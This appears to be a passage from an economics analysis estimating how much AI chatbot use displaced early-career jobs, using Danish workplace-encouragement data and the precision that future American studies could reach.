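The Danish data rule out more possible effects, because they record which workplaces encouraged workers to use AI. Encouragement raised the share of workers who used chatbots by about 35 percentage points. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) estimated that users saved about 3 percent of their time, so encouragement saved roughly 1 percent of all hours at these workplaces. Meng and Chen calculate that the data rule out a loss of early-career jobs larger than about 0.36 percent of total employment there. If only early-career workers lost jobs, employers turned at most about a third of the saved time into job cuts. This limit assumes that workers who took up chatbots because of encouragement saved as much time as other users, and it leaves out any cuts that employers made to the same extent whether or not they encouraged AI use.

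American comparisons will become more informative if people use AI more. If AI's share of work time doubled and each hour of use saved as much time as it does now, full displacement would lower relative employment in exposed occupations by about 9 percent. A study with the same margin of error could then distinguish full displacement from no effect, but it might still miss a loss one third as large.
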